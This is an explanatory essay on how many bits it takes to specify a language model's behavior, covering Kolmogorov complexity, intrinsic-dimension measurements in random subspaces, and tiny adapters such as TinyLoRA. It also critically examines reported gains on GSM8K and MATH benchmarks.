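# How Few Bits Specify a Model's Behavior: Evidence from Intrinsic Dimension and Prompt Tuning

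## What it means to specify a model's behavior in bits

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Training on an enormous amount of writing sets the program's billions of numbers so that it predicts well what comes next. Researchers and companies then adapt the model to particular work, such as answering questions or solving mathematics problems. They can often do this by training a few additional numbers or by putting a few lines of text before the user's request. If such small changes can redirect a large model, how much information does it take to specify its behavior? And does the answer matter when another AI system writes the added text?

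Two results show how few bits can change a model's behavior. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) froze all 7.6 billion parameters of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained thirteen new ones, which occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 76% to 91%, but a table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2%, which would leave a gain of only a few points. The average over six mathematics tests is better evidence. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with the thirteen parameters, and to 55.2% when training changed the whole model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) wrote the change as a complete program and counted its length. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the open model Olmo3-32B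 to 72.2% on GSM8K, where the models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help.

Suppose the small change is a message from a second AI system that can only write messages. Call that system the advisor, and call the capable model that reads the messages and acts the executor. How much influence an advisor has when limited to short messages depends on the executor's low-bit steerability, meaning how much a message of few bits can change what the executor does.

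### Weights, tokens and ways to change a model

The numbers inside a model are its weights, or parameters. The model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand or more. At each step, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Pretraining adjusts the weights over a huge collection of text until these predictions are good. Olmo3-7B was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert to 23.7 terabytes. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but may well follow a question with more questions. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more selective set of material. It can use worked examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. A base model that has been fine-tuned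 to follow instructions or to reason is called a post-trained model. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and places text before the request, which changes the probabilities of everything that follows.

### Bits and code length

The bit comes from telephone and telegraph engineering. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) treated a message as one choice from a set of possible messages and measured information by the logarithm of the set's size. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and specifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. A relay with two positions stores one bit, and ten relays, which have 1,024 joint positions, store ten.

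When the possibilities are not equally likely, specifying an event of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. There are 2ᵏ binary strings of length k, so a k-bit code word uses up 1/2ᵏ of the available code space (in a code where no word is the beginning of another, so that the receiver can tell where each word ends). The average message is shortest when each event's share of that space equals its probability. An event with an even chance then takes one bit, and an event with a chance of one in 1,024 takes ten. In Shannon's figures, E makes up about 12% of English text and W about 2%, so E takes 3.1 bits and W takes 5.6. A code that ignored these frequencies would use about 4.8 bits for every letter and space. Telegraphers had already made rough use of the difference by giving E a single dot.

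The number of bits needed to send a message depends on the probabilities that the sender and receiver share. A language model supplies these probabilities for text, so a sentence takes fewer bits to encode under a model that predicts it well than under one that predicts it poorly.

### The shortest program

Shannon's measure needs a set of possible messages, and many objects have no natural one. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, Kolmogorov (1968; first published in Russian in 1965) asked how much information *War and Peace* contains, and whether it is reasonable to put the novel in a set of "possible novels". He proposed measuring a single object by the programs that produce it. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts.

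Ten thousand ones in a row and the first million digits of π both have low complexity, because a short program can print each of them. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, show this by counting: there are too few short programs for every string to have its own. Fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a program more than k bits shorter than the string itself, so fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

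Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. If y is unrelated to x, K(x|y) is about as large as K(x). If y is x itself, the program only has to copy its input, so K(x|y) is almost zero. The difference K(x) − K(x|y) measures how much information y contains about x. For language models, y is the model's weights and x is the desired behavior. A behavior is rarely one fixed string, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues use task complexity, where the program must reach a stated score instead of printing an exact output.

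These definitions leave the programming language open. Changing the language changes K(x) by at most a constant that depends on the two languages and not on x. Grünwald and Vitányi explain this through a compiler. If a Lisp program that can run Java is combined with the shortest Java program that prints x, the result is a Lisp program that prints x. It is longer than the Java program only by the length of the translator, which is the same for every x. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) make the same point with Lisp and Python, and add that the constant may be large and becomes irrelevant only for long strings.

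Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices of language to change the length of a description by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. That difference is negligible for *War and Peace*, but it is as large as a 208-bit adapter (a small set of trained numbers added to a frozen model), so figures this small are meaningful only with a statement of what they leave out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take a Python interpreter with all its libraries as their machine and don't count its length. Even so, the bare scripts for their prompting and small-data methods take between 2,832 and 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program used one of these scripts, as its length suggests, then only about 650 to 1,530 of its bits had to do with mathematics. Morris and colleagues count the adapter's thirteen numbers but not the code that spreads them across the model, so their 208 bits are not directly comparable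 with the 4,358 bits.

### Why shared context shortens messages

To illustrate conditional complexity, suppose two librarians each have the same million books, numbered the same way. One can tell the other which book to fetch by sending its number. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, twenty bits are enough to identify any book, however long it is.

Without the shared collection, the librarian has to send the text itself. A novel of 500,000 characters takes four million bits in plain eight-bit encoding. Good prediction reduces this. Kolmogorov reported tests at Moscow State University in which people guessed how literary texts continued, and the results indicated that such texts need no more than 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character. At that rate the novel would still take 450,000 to 700,000 bits, more than twenty thousand times as many as the catalogue number. The guessers also relied on shared context, since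 they knew the language and the style.

Doubling the collection adds one bit to the message. If half of all requests are for one book, and both librarians know this, a code can give that book a one-bit name. If a book is missing from the shelves, the sender must again send its full text, however the books are numbered. Telegraph companies used this scheme commercially. Shannon mentions standard greeting telegrams, in which a short sequence of numbers stood for a sentence or two.

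*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes a setup in which Alice wants to send Bob a model she has trained. Bob has the same starting model and the training questions, but not the answers. Sending the trained weights could take billions of bits, so Alice instead sends the answers one at a time, encoding each with the current model's probabilities. Bob decodes each answer and performs the same training step as Alice, which keeps their models identical. An answer to which the model already gives probability one half takes one bit, and answers tend to take fewer bits as the model learns to predict them.

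### Cautions in reading a bit count

The number of bits in a set of parameters depends on how many parameters there are and how precisely the computer stores each one. Thirteen parameters take up 208 bits at 16 bits each and 416 at 32 bits each, and a single number with unlimited digits could in principle encode a whole library. Morris and colleagues found that, for the same total number of bits, a smaller set of 32-bit parameters outperformed a larger set of 16-bit ones.

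Every measured figure is also only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description. No program can compute K(x) for every x. If such a program existed, a second program could use it to find and print the first string with complexity at least m. The second program would need roughly 2 log₂ m bits to encode m, plus a fixed amount for the rest. For large m that total is far less than m, so the string would have a description shorter than its shortest description, which is a contradiction. An experimenter who finds a short program that works has proved that the complexity is no greater than that program's length, but failing to find a shorter one proves very little about whether one exists.

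The length of a task's description given the model does not measure how much the model contains. One bit is enough to choose between two encyclopedias. Vergara-Browne and colleagues express the relation as an inequality, in which the complexity of a task without the model is at most its complexity given the model, plus the complexity of the model, plus a constant. The complexity of the Qwen model could be as large as its stored weights, about 122 billion bits at 16 bits each. The thirteen numbers can specify skill at word problems in 208 bits only because the model is already given. Nobody knows how many bits the skill would take without the model, since estimating that would mean finding the shortest program that solves such problems from scratch.

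### Specification, capability and search

Specification length is the number of bits needed to identify the desired behavior, given a model that can already produce it. Capability information is the information a model must hold or receive to carry out the behavior. Search effort is the number of trials, or the amount of computation, needed to find a short message that works. In the librarians' example, the specification length is the twenty bits of the catalogue number, the capability information is in the books on the shelves, and the search effort is the work of finding out which number belongs to the book they want.

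Specifying an objective to a given precision requires a minimum number of bits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers a designer who conveys an objective to an agent through a message of exactly k bits, where the agent's version of the objective depends on the true one only through that message. The agent's version then carries at most k bits of information about the true objective, because all of that information must pass through the message, whose entropy (average information) is at most k bits. Twenty bits can therefore single out one of about a million behaviors, and 208 bits one of about 4 × 10⁶². The theorem doesn't limit how much those behaviors differ, so a single bit could switch an executor between two entirely different courses of action.

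A message must also include the bits needed to specify an ability if it teaches the model one it lacks, but not if it elicits one the model already has. Morris and colleagues theorize that the knowledge needed for GSM8K was already in the weights, and that their thirteen numbers mainly changed the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer.

None of the definitions above measures how much search it takes to find the bits. Kolmogorov called this an important disadvantage of his own measure, which ignores the difficulty of preparing the program. The omitted search can be large. For the thirteen numbers, one training run used about 90,000 attempts (7,500 problems, three passes and four attempts per problem). Morris and colleagues also tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, which would bring the total for one adapter size to about 1.9 million attempts. An advisor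 that writes the right message on the first try still relies on earlier search, done in its own training or by the people whose texts it learned from.

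## Measuring intrinsic dimension by training in a random subspace

The thirteen-parameter adapter has a precursor in work on small image classifiers. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) asked how many numbers training has to adjust before a network performs well. They trained only a set of values that a fixed random map spread over all the weights, and defined the intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of these values that reaches a given share of full training's performance.

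*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* illustrates the idea with a list of 1,000 numbers. The first hundred must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on, which makes ten requirements. A list that meets them can change in 990 independent directions and still meet them. The solutions therefore form a flat set of dimension s = 990 in a space of dimension D = 1,000, and the intrinsic dimension is D − s = 10, the number of requirements.

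Nobody can do this algebra for a real neural network, so Li and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension by experiment. Let θ₀ be the network's D starting weights. A random number generator fills a matrix P that has D rows and d columns, with each column scaled to length one. The weights of the network are then

θ = θ₀ + P v,

where v is a list of d numbers that all start at zero. Training adjusts v by gradient descent and leaves θ₀ and P alone. The experimenter repeats this with larger values of d until the network reaches 90% of the performance it has when training can change every weight. That value of d is called d90.

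Each number in v shifts all the weights, in proportions that P fixes, so a d90 of 750 doesn't mean that only 750 weights matter. *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks* (2026), which uses this method, adds that a low d90 doesn't make the finished model smaller.

A random subspace can contain a good solution if the set of good solutions has enough dimensions. In three dimensions, a random line almost always hits a given plane but almost always misses a given line. In general, a random d-dimensional subspace meets a flat solution set of dimension s when d + s is at least D. A small d90 therefore indicates that the set of good solutions has a dimension close to D.

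Real solution sets are curved and have edges, so Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, replaced s with a measure of how large the region of good weights looks from the starting point. In their experiments, the chance of success rose abruptly from zero to one as d passed a threshold. Their formula puts this threshold near D − w², where w is the region's Gaussian width (roughly, its average extent over random directions) after projection onto a sphere around the starting weights. The threshold was lower when training began from partly trained weights, because the region looks larger from closer up. Pretraining a language model should have the same effect, since it moves the starting weights closer to good solutions for many tasks.

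### Small networks, and the seed as a compressed description

Li and colleagues began with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A fully connected network with 199,210 weights had a d90 of about 750, or 0.4% of its weights. LeNet, a convolutional network with 44,426 weights, had a d90 of about 290. Across twenty fully connected networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, d90 varied by a factor of only 1.33, so the extra weights mostly made the set of solutions larger.

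Harder tasks needed more trainable numbers. CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, took 9,000 with a fully connected network and 2,900 with LeNet. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a network of 1.25 million weights had still not reached the threshold at d = 500,000. Balancing a pole in a simulator took four numbers, making a simulated humanoid walk took 700, and playing the video game Pong from the screen image took 6,000.

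The method also compresses the network. Anyone who has the same code can regenerate θ₀ and P from the seeds of the random number generator, so a sender only has to transmit two seeds and the 750 trained numbers. Li and colleagues calculate that this reduces the MNIST network from 793 kilobytes to 3.2 kilobytes. They treat d as an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the solution and say they cannot tell how tight the bound is.

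An experiment in "Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" suggests that this bound can be very loose. When the labels of 50,000 MNIST training images were shuffled at random, so that the network could only memorize them, d90 rose to 190,000, or 3.8 numbers per label. At 32 bits per number, that is about 6.1 million bits. A random choice among ten digits takes only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so a plain list of all 50,000 labels would take about 166,000 bits. The subspace description was about 37 times as long as that list. The ratio may be quite different for tasks with real structure, where nobody knows how many bits are needed.

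### Fine-tuning pretrained language models

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) extended the method to language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They set θ₀ to the weights of a pretrained model instead of random ones, so that v = 0 gives the pretrained model. They worked mainly with BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in missing words. Both have at most a few hundred million weights, so the results are for language models far smaller than those now in use.

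Storing P was the practical obstacle. For RoBERTa-Large and d = 1,000, the matrix alone would fill 1.42 terabytes. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore used the Fastfood transform, which multiplies v by a matrix that behaves like a random one without ever writing that matrix out. It computes the product in five cheap steps:

M = H G Π H B.

The matrices are applied from right to left. B flips the signs of the entries at random, H (a Hadamard matrix, made of plus and minus ones) mixes them all together, Π shuffles them, G multiplies each by a random number from a normal distribution, and H mixes them again. The computer only has to store B, Π and G, each as a single list, and there is a fast algorithm for multiplying by H.

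They also tried a structure-aware variant. In the plain version, the random map covers all the model's weights as one long list, regardless of layer. The structure-aware version still trains d numbers in total, but uses one per layer as a scale factor λ, so training can make the random update larger in some layers than in others.

The two main test tasks were MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, and QQP, where it decides whether two questions ask the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples and QQP about 363,000. Aghajanyan and colleagues tried 100 values of d between 10 and 10,000 for each model and task, with four learning rates for each value. Finding one d90 could therefore take 400 training runs, a search effort that d90 itself leaves out. Their estimates were:

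| Model | MRPC, structure-aware | MRPC, plain | QQP, structure-aware | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

The best-known result is an intrinsic dimension of 207 for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC. The 207 trained values and a random seed fit in less than a kilobyte, and Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret this size as the length of the task's description for a receiver who already has RoBERTa.

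If that reading is right, a better model should need a shorter description. To test this, they pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured d90 on six tasks every 10,000 updates, up to 200,000. d90 fell throughout, even though pretraining never used data from those tasks. They also compared existing models of many sizes and families on MRPC and found that larger models tended to have lower d90. That comparison is weaker evidence because the models also differed in training data and method, and training a matched series was too expensive. Both trends fit the librarians' example, since the specification gets shorter as the model holds more of the capability information.

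Aghajanyan and colleagues used the same idea to explain why fine-tuning a huge model on a few thousand examples doesn't simply memorize them. Their generalization bound is

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + O(√(d/n)),

where n is the number of training examples. The total number of weights doesn't appear. The bound holds only for models trained inside the subspace, and they leave open whether ordinary fine-tuning stays in such a small space.

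The proof allows each of the d trained numbers r possible values, which puts d log r under the square root, but the O notation then hides log r as a constant. With base-2 logarithms, d log r is the length of the description in bits. For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, 207 numbers of 32 bits make 6,624 bits, or 1.8 bits per training example. A yes-or-no label takes at most one bit, so a receiver who already had the sentence pairs could get all the labels in a shorter message and do the fine-tuning themselves. An error term of the order of √1.8 also rules nothing out. On QQP, 774 numbers take 24,768 bits for 363,000 examples, or 0.07 bits per example, so the description is much shorter than the labels and the bound begins to be informative.

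### Subspaces taken from training itself

A random subspace is a crude choice because most of its directions have nothing to do with the task. To find better directions, Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, first fine-tuned a model in full and saved its weights after each pass through the data (32 times for most tasks). They used singular value decomposition to extract the main directions in which each layer's weights had moved. Then they returned to the pretrained weights and trained again, letting each layer move only along its own 32 directions.

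RoBERTa-Base reached 87.21% on MRPC this way, against 89.31% for full fine-tuning. With 32 random directions per layer, it reached only 68.38%. Over eight language tasks, the averages were 84.40 for the chosen directions, 71.13 for random ones and 85.43 for full fine-tuning. Larsen and colleagues had found that 20 to 60 directions from an earlier training run were enough for full accuracy in small image networks.

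The 32 numbers per layer don't fully describe these tasks, because much of the information about the task has moved from v into the map. A seed is enough to rebuild a random subspace, but rebuilding Zhang and colleagues' directions requires fine-tuning the model first, and each direction has as many numbers as the layer has weights. Zhang and colleagues also trained the input embeddings and the final classifier in the usual way, outside the subspace, so their count omits many more trained numbers.

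The count would be fairer if the sender and receiver could agree on the directions before knowing the task. Zhang and colleagues came close to this by building a seven-dimensional subspace from the tasks in their set other than the one being tested. RoBERTa-Base reached 80.44% on MRPC in this subspace, compared with 68.38% in eight random dimensions. Directions that help with one language task evidently help with others, so a sender and receiver who had stored them in advance could reuse them.

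The pretrained weights are another source of directions that both sides already have. In *PMSS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) select rows and columns of each weight matrix, freeze them, and train only a small matrix that combines them, so a list of row and column numbers specifies the subspace. On the GSM8K word problems, they report gains of 12.89% for LLaMA2-7B, 5.61% for Mistral-7B and 3.11% for Gemma-7B over low-rank adapters. They aimed for accurate, efficient fine-tuning rather than the smallest possible d, so these results don't give a d90 for any of the models.

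### What 90% of full performance means

Zhang and colleagues report that full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Base scores 89.31% on MRPC, which puts the 90% threshold at 80.38%. With the layers between the embeddings and the classifier frozen, the model scored 68.38%, the same as with random directions. A program that always answered "paraphrase" would also get this score, because 279 of the 408 pairs in the validation set are paraphrases.

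Full fine-tuning therefore adds 20.9 points to what a constant answer achieves, and a model passes the 90% threshold after adding 12.0 of them. That is 57% of the improvement. In general, if full accuracy is A and the larger class makes up a share b of the examples, the threshold requires only

(0.9A − b) / (A − b)

of what training adds. On a task with two equal classes and a full accuracy of 90%, this comes to 78%. If full training on MRPC reached only 75%, the threshold would be 67.5%, and the constant answer would pass with no trained numbers at all. Requiring 90% of the improvement instead would raise the MRPC threshold for RoBERTa-Base from 80.4% to 87.2%. The 207 numbers for RoBERTa-Large probably describe not much more than half of what fine-tuning teaches the model about paraphrases.

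Other tasks have the same problem. With its middle layers frozen, RoBERTa-Base still passed 90% of its full score on QQP (82.81% against a threshold of 82.55%) and on the film-review task SST-2 (85.32% against 84.86%). A model can therefore pass without any change to the layers that do most of the processing. This doesn't prove that d90 is zero, because the embeddings and classifier were still free to change.

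The weak threshold doesn't account for the trends that Aghajanyan and colleagues found. A weaker model has a lower full accuracy, so the formula above sets an easier threshold for it, but early checkpoints and small models still had the higher d90. If anything, a stricter threshold would have made the trends steeper.

Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, define the intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane meets the solution set with probability one. Under this definition, if the solution set is bounded, the intrinsic dimension equals D, the dimension of the entire weight space, however simple the task. To get a useful number, one has to count near-solutions as solutions or accept that some random planes will miss. Li and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in practice. When they required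 100% of full performance, the result could be nearly as high as D or drop sharply, depending on tiny differences in accuracy, so they settled on 90% as a compromise.

The choice of baseline accuracy can change d by an order of magnitude. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet (a deeper convolutional network) needed between 1,000 and 2,000 numbers to reach 90% of LeNet's accuracy. It needed between 20,000 and 50,000 to reach 90% of its own accuracy, which was much higher than LeNet's.

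### Measurements since 2025

Recent measurements of this kind have mostly used small or specialized networks. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), for example, networks that solve physical equations matched the loss of full training when trained in a random ten-dimensional subspace. For language models, papers still cite the figures from 2020, sometimes incorrectly. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports a d90 of about 200 for RoBERTa-Base on MRPC, but the original table lists that figure for RoBERTa-Large and 896 for RoBERTa-Base.

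Some newer figures for large language models are also called intrinsic dimension but measure a different quantity. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki, 2025) estimates the dimension of the surface near which a model's token vectors lie. This dimension indicates how redundant the vectors are, not how many values one would have to train to change the model's behavior.

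In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned bert-tiny, a pretrained language model with only 4.4 million weights, on SST-2. They recorded the d at which half of the runs came within a fixed margin of full fine-tuning's training loss. This was 1,792 with one kind of random map and 2,560 with another. Both figures are above the 896 that RoBERTa-Base needed on MRPC and QQP, which fits the trend with model size, but the task and the criterion for success were different. Cheng and colleagues warn against extending the result to large language models.

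Their other experiments show that the estimate depends considerably on the procedure. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, changing the random map raised the midpoint from 3,072 to 6,144, and replacing the AdamW optimizer with plain gradient descent with momentum raised it by a further factor of 1.6 to 2. For two small image networks, loosening the margin for success by a factor of 20 lowered the midpoint by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6.

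The measured dimension depends even more on the full-training result it has to match. A ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights reached its training-loss target on CIFAR-10 with about 6,000 trained numbers. When Cheng and colleagues trained the full network more carefully and used its lower loss as the target, none of the dimensions they had tried was enough. In a separate experiment, they used more data, took equal care with both methods, and compared accuracy on new images. Subspace training matched full training there, but with 1,048,576 trained numbers, equal to 9.4% of the network's weight count.

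## Adapters with a handful of trained numbers

Li and colleagues spread each trained number over all the weights of a network. People who fine-tune large language models usually use an adapter instead, which adds small trained corrections to individual weight matrices. Morris and colleagues reduced the count of trained numbers to thirteen by combining an existing small adapter with the fixed random map from the previous section.

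### From LoRA to TinyLoRA

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and an adapter typically changes seven matrices in each, for a total of 196.

The standard method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB.

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. Training changes only A and B. At rank r = 1, A is a single column and B a single row, so correcting a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights takes 8,000 trained numbers instead of 16 million. LoRA can't train fewer numbers than this, because the column and the row must be as long as the sides of the matrix.

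LoRA-XS removes the dependence on matrix size. It begins with the singular value decomposition of W, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple terms. Each term measures how far the input points in one direction, multiplies the result by a fixed strength, and outputs that much of another direction. LoRA-XS takes the r strongest terms and trains only a small matrix R, with r rows and r columns, that sits between them:

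W′ = W + U Σ R Vᵀ.

The columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions, and Σ holds the strengths. At r = 1, R is a single number, so training can only make the strongest term of the matrix stronger or weaker. At r = 2, R has four numbers, so training can also connect the input of one term to the output of the other.

Even at r = 1, LoRA-XS needs one number for every matrix. TinyLoRA gets below that by letting matrices share their numbers. It writes R as a weighted sum of fixed random matrices P₁ to P_u:

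W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ.

Training changes only the weights v₁ to v_u, and any group of matrices can share them. If all 196 matrices share one set, the whole adapter has u trained numbers, and u can be as small as one. The figure of thirteen is consistent with using one number for every sixteen matrices, since 196 matrices divide into thirteen groups of at most sixteen.

| Adapter for Qwen2.5-7B | Trained numbers |
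|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | about 81 million |
| LoRA, rank 1 | about 2.5 million |
| LoRA-XS, rank 32 | about 200,000 |
| LoRA-XS, rank 1 | 196 |
| TinyLoRA, one number per sixteen matrices | 13 |
| TinyLoRA, one number for all matrices | 1 |

*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) makes the connection with random subspaces explicit. Together, the entries of every R form one long list, which has 784 entries for Qwen2.5-7B at r = 2. TinyLoRA produces this list by multiplying a fixed random matrix by the short list of trained numbers. It is therefore the method of Li and colleagues, applied inside a 784-dimensional space that comes from the model's strongest directions.

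Anyone who has the model can recompute U, Σ and V, and can regenerate the random matrices from a seed. But the decomposition does not determine the sign of each pair of directions, and Kulkarni and colleagues found that the same software chose different signs on different types of graphics processor. At r = 2, a receiver with other hardware could build a different adapter from the same thirteen numbers, so the sender and receiver must also agree on the signs.

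In tests on 3B models, Morris and colleagues found that r = 2 worked slightly better than r = 1, while higher ranks did worse. For a fixed total of trained numbers, they also got better results when small groups of matrices each shared one number than when larger groups each shared several.

### Rewards and worked examples

Morris and colleagues trained these adapters with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. For each problem the model writes several solutions, four in the GSM8K experiments, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The solution's advantage is

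(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training then raises the probability of tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the others. If all four solutions are right, or all four are wrong, the group has no effect.

Supervised training uses worked solutions instead and makes every token in them more probable. With few trained numbers it did much worse. Starting from 76%, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached these scores on GSM8K:

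| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

A single number trained by reinforcement learning added about four points. Supervised training worked best with at least a million.

Their explanation starts from what each method asks the adapter to absorb. For a problem x with the worked solution y, supervised training minimizes

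−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. With base-2 logarithms, this sum is the number of bits needed to encode the solution under the model. It covers the wording, the layout and the order of the steps as well as the mathematics, and nothing in the data marks which of these matter. If a solution has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the training signal contains 100 bits, most of them probably about style.

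In reinforcement learning the model writes the solutions itself, so only the reward brings in outside information. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so the rewards for k attempts at a problem carry at most k bits. New attempts also help separate signal from noise. Wording unrelated to correctness appears in both right and wrong solutions, so its effects tend to cancel, while the effects of anything that makes answers right add up.

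The limit of one bit per attempt is only part of the explanation, because the 90,000 attempts in one GSM8K run can still supply up to 90,000 bits, more than 400 times what thirteen 16-bit numbers can store. Most of the reward information must therefore be lost too, so the argument depends mainly on the cancellation. Morris and colleagues offer this account as a hypothesis.

The experiment by Morris and colleagues also changed both the training method and the source of the training text. Reinforcement learning used text that the model had written, while supervised training used the answers supplied with the problems. The theoretical argument assumes correct worked solutions written by the model itself. Supervised training on such solutions would show how much of the difference comes from the reward and how much from the unfamiliar style of the supplied answers. They acknowledge that training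 on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

### What the untrained model already scores

The gain from training thirteen numbers depends on the model's starting score, which Morris and colleagues give as both 76% and 88.2%. Kulkarni and colleagues measured 90.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with random sampling and 91.7% when the model always took the most probable token. By their measurements, the model scores about as well before the thirteen numbers are trained as it does afterward.

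The results for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct have the same kind of mismatch. Morris and colleagues report that training raised its GSM8K accuracy by more than ten points, to 70%. Its accuracy before training must therefore have been below 60%, but the table for their MATH experiments lists it as 76.0%, which is higher than the trained model's 70%. The GSM8K experiments probably used a prompt, an answer format or a grader that lowered the models' scores, and part of the gain came from adapting to it. If so, a better prompt would have produced that part of the gain without training.

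The average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, but almost two thirds of the rise came from AIME24 and AMC23, two sets of competition problems with only 30 and 40 questions. On the other four tests the average gain was 5.3 points, compared with 10.1 for full training. Morris and colleagues measured the adapter scores themselves but took the untrained and fully trained scores from the earlier paper whose training recipe they followed, so any difference in how the two groups ran the tests would look like an effect of training.

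Such a difference could account for the whole gain. Kulkarni and colleagues report scores for the untrained model on the same six tests. These scores average 48.4% with sampling and 51.4% without it, and the 51.4% is higher than the 50.1% after training.

They also trained the model themselves and found almost no room to improve it. Reinforcement learning with up to four trained numbers changed its sampled accuracy by at most 0.7 points on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. Training sixteen numbers added 0.1 points on each. Even LoRA added only 2.9 points on MATH-500.

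This is an inexact replication. Kulkarni and colleagues made all the matrices share the same numbers and set the learning rate by a rule instead of trying several. More importantly, they cut off every solution at 1,024 tokens, where Morris and colleagues had allowed 3,072 or 4,096. If the thirteen numbers help mainly by making solutions longer, as Morris and colleagues suggest, the shorter limit could hide the effect. An experiment with the longer limit, and with the same test procedure before and after training, would answer the question. Until someone runs it, the thirteen-number result is weak evidence that the adapter improved reasoning.

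### Sampling and the most probable answer

Base models give clearer results, because they have more to gain and Kulkarni and colleagues tested them in the same way before and after training. Their study covers ten models and 2,098 training runs. For the base model Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, reinforcement learning produced these gains in sampled accuracy, from a start of 43.5%:

| Trained numbers | Gain in points | Share of the largest gain |
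|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9 | 24% |
| 16 | 14.3 | 50% |
| 256 | 16.9 | 59% |
| 81 million (LoRA) | 28.5 | 100% |

Training more numbers doesn't always give a larger gain. Training one number added 4.8 points, while training two added only 2.2. Each size uses a new set of random directions rather than adding to the smaller set, so luck matters when there are only a few.

These scores average over four solutions, each generated by drawing every token at random according to the model's probabilities. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. This raised the untrained model's accuracy from 43.5% to 64.0%, a gain of 20.5 points. Training the 256 numbers raised sampled accuracy by less, to 60.4%, and raised greedy accuracy by only 3.1 points.

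The contrast is sharper on GSM8K. The untrained base model scored 64.9% with sampling and 88.0% with greedy decoding. Training sixteen numbers raised the sampled score by 12.7 points, but no TinyLoRA adapter trained by reinforcement learning changed the greedy score by more than 1.3 points. These adapters seem mostly to have made the model give its most probable answer more reliably. That is useful when a system samples its output, but the model already had the ability to solve the problems. LoRA did more on MATH-500, raising sampled accuracy to 72.0%, well above the untrained model's greedy score.

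### Other families and larger models

Most of the striking results come from Qwen models. Morris and colleagues found that Llama-3 models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved on its starting score with fewer than five numbers, but reached 85% on GSM8K with 500. Among 3B models with 100 trained numbers, Llama scored 60% and Qwen 74%.

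The base models that Kulkarni and colleagues tested differ even more. Training at most four numbers with reinforcement learning changed the GSM8K and MATH-500 scores of Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by no more than 1.9 points. Mistral's sampled score on GSM8K fell slightly.

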